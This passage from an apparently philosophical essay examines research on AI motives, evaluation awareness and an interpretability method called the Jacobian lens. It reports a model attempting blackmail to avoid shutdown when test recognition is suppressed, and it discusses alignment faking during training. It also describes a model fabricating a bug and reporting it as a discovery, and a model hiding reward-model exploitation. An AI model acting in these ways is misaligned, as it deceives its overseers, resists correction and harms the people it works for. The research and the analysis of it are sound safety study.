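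Even a model that passed all these tests might not care about anybody. A good swindler also responds to morally relevant facts, because he has to know which ones would alarm his victim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a stronger sense of competence, which includes motivation and concern for others, and denies that current models have it. The tests in the *Nature* paper, which are about the weaker sense, can rule out a model that doesn't know which facts matter, but the calculating robot and the caring one could both pass.

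### When the model recognises the test

Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour elsewhere seems a more direct way to catch a calculating agent. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this difficult, because a model that behaves well only when observed will pass any test it recognises.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much this mattered in one case. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The researchers ran six versions of the story 30 times each, then repeated the runs after removing the patterns of internal activity that correspond to words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation".

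| | Unaltered model | Recognition of the test removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said in its reasoning that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model attempted blackmail in about 7% of such situations when the recognition was removed. A developer who saw only the first column could reasonably have concluded that the rate was below 2%.

The figures also suggest that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In 29% of the ordinary runs, or about 52, the model didn't call the situation a test. If it had been unaware in those runs and had behaved like the altered model, about four of them should have contained a blackmail attempt. None did, and the chance of that would have been about 2%. So either the model often noticed the test without saying so, or removing the patterns did more than make it unaware of the test. The second explanation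 is quite possible, because a model that has lost the concept of "fake" may also be worse at doubting what it reads.

The other 167 altered runs are encouraging because in most of them the model still refused on ethical grounds, for instance that blackmail would be wrong whatever the model's own situation. The experiment comes close to giving the model the ring of Gyges, and the model usually behaved decently. But a 7% failure rate would be alarming in a system that handles millions of mailboxes, even if few of them contained a comparable temptation.

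More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. The tester needs the model to find a threat, a compromising secret and a way to use it within a handful of emails, and real inboxes seldom look like that. Models can recognise a test more easily when it makes wrongdoing more convenient.

### Fear of shutdown, or a familiar plot

The blackmail scenario also tests self-preservation, and the altered model's reasoning treated the shutdown as a real threat to its existence. This could reflect a drive to survive, or the model may instead be continuing a familiar kind of story. Language models are trained on many stories in which a machine learns that someone is about to switch it off and fights back, and the scenario's affair, secret and deadline resemble the plot of a thriller.

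Some of what Gurnee and colleagues found inside the model fits this suspicion. Before the model began to reply, its internal activity corresponded to words that included "leverage" and "threatening", but also "assassination" and "murder". The last two fit a thriller better than a dispute about office software. They could also reflect a real fear of destruction in a system that learned about fear from books.

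The objection matters more for the proposed contracts between people and AI systems than for complaint (a). An executive who receives a blackmail email is no better off if the sender was following a script, but the contracts depend on the AI having a steady stake in its own future. If a model defends itself only when its situation resembles a story, it won't reliably want a right to continued existence or be deterred by the threat of deletion.

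Less dramatic tests would better distinguish a standing wish to survive from a habit of completing plots. Researchers could put a planned shutdown into hundreds of routine tasks, with no villain or secret, and give the model small opportunities to delay it. A model with a standing wish to survive should take some of these opportunities, while one that is completing a plot should rarely take them. Researchers could also tell the model that its replacement will do the same work equally well, to see whether it objects only to the work being interrupted.

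### Pretending for a good reason

A model may behave differently under observation for unselfish reasons. Suppose developers have taught a model to refuse requests that would hurt people, and it then learns that the developers are about to train it to grant those requests. If it refuses during training, the training will change its values, but if it complies while the developers are watching, it may keep those values and go back to refusing afterwards.

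The model in this example is only pretending to comply, but it might be doing so to protect the people it would otherwise harm later. That reason resembles Gandhi's for refusing the pill that would make him want to kill. The model also behaves worse when watched than when alone, the opposite of what Glaucon predicted of the man with the ring. A gap between observed and unobserved conduct therefore shows that a model is acting strategically, but not why.

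A tester could investigate why a model pretends by varying what the training would change. If the model pretends in order to protect people, it should accept training that alters only its taste in poetry and welcome training that makes it better at avoiding harm. If it resists both, it is more likely to be trying to preserve its current character for its own sake.

Developers would have reason to worry about either model. Even a real moral motive doesn't make an agent trustworthy, because a model that deceives its developers to protect good values would presumably also deceive them to protect bad values it believed were good, and they would lose the chance to correct it.

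### Looking for the reasons inside

A model's explanation of why it did something can be misleading about its motive. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced its answer to begin with the option it had rejected. The model then argued for that option 88% of the time. Internal activity corresponding to the word "BUT" had risen sharply, a sign of an objection that didn't appear in its answer.

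They detected such signs with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer *l* it holds a long list of numbers, *h*(*l*), for every word or piece of a word, and it chooses its next word from the list at the final layer. The lens estimates how a small change at one layer would affect that final list:

J(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(*l*)

The average covers a thousand texts and, within each, the effects on the current word and all later ones. Multiplying the model's activity at a layer by J(*l*), then converting the result into words in the usual way, gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. The model may never say them in the current text. Averaging over many texts picks out what the activity generally disposes the model to say.

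The method can distinguish a lie from a mistake. In one evaluation, a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed to find a bug in some software, so it added one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. Someone reading only the final report might have thought the false claim was an honest mistake.

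The lens can also reveal a concealed aim. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the programs that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this from users. When applied to the start of the model's replies, the lens listed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at some layers, even when the question was an ordinary sum. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. However, the researchers using the lens already knew the aim, so they knew which words to count. A developer looking for an unknown aim would have to pick out the relevant words from a long list of mostly unrelated ones.

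The words can also mislead, because the lens lists ideas without showing how the model relates them. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared on the list while the unaltered Sonnet 4.5 read the executive's emails, yet the model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. The same words can appear whether a model merely notices an opportunity or intends to take it.

One of the Anthropic experiments bears on Sekatskaya's worry that a model could disguise its internal states from inspection. The researchers told a model to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden idea still appeared near the top of the lens's list in nearly every trial, across 40 different ideas. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. So this model, at least, couldn't keep an idea out of its internal states when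 told to. This is weaker evidence about models whose training has rewarded concealment, which are the kind that concern Sekatskaya.

Gurnee and colleagues agree with her that inspection isn't enough, but mostly for different reasons. Well-practised behaviour can bypass the activity that the lens reads, so the lens might miss a bad habit. It might also miss a plan built on an idea that has no single-word name. Likewise, if honesty had become second nature to a model, as Hume thought it does to people, the lens might detect no thought of honesty.

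### From a moral thought to a moral motive

A model may contain a moral idea that doesn't affect what it does. To test whether such ideas affect behavior, Gurnee and colleagues first had to put them into a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it partway through thousands of tasks, asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained it to give answers based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They didn't train it on how to carry out the tasks themselves. Afterwards they tested it without asking any such question.

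In one test, the researchers asked for a progress report after an agent had invented a software bug. In another, they gave the model a job, such as medical consultant, with a hidden instruction to mislead people. A language model scored the replies from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (openly deceptive). The researchers then removed the patterns corresponding to words such as "ethical" and "honest" and tested the model again.

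| | Before training | After training | After training, with ethical ideas removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Job with a hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the ideas about honesty undid most of the improvement on the first test and about half of the improvement on the second. Removing them from the model as it was before training made no difference on the first test. The trained model's honesty therefore depended partly on these ideas, which its replies alone could not have shown.

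Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev returned wallets from different mixtures of concern and hope of reward. Researchers can investigate the same question about motives in a model by removing one of its reasons for acting and seeing whether it still acts the same way. The blackmail experiment removed the thought of being in a test, and the honesty experiment removed ethical ideas. The experiments used different models and tasks, so their results are less informative together than if both had used the same model and task.

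Even a matched pair of results would leave some doubt about motive. A model might use the idea of honesty because its trainers seem to want it, much as the shopkeeper thinks about fair prices because his customers want them. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove all the model's ideas of approval, reward and later consequences for itself, then check that it still told the truth and could still reason properly. They would also need to remove its idea of the other person's interests and see whether it stayed honest. If the model stayed honest after the first removal but not after the second, it would be responding to the person rather than to what it stood to gain.

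That would satisfy a functionalist, but not Véliz, who thinks that acting for moral reasons requires feeling. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. When they suppressed the activity that the lens reads, models used flatter, more mechanical language to describe their own experience, but also to describe a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The change in language may therefore not be evidence that the activity has something to do with feeling.
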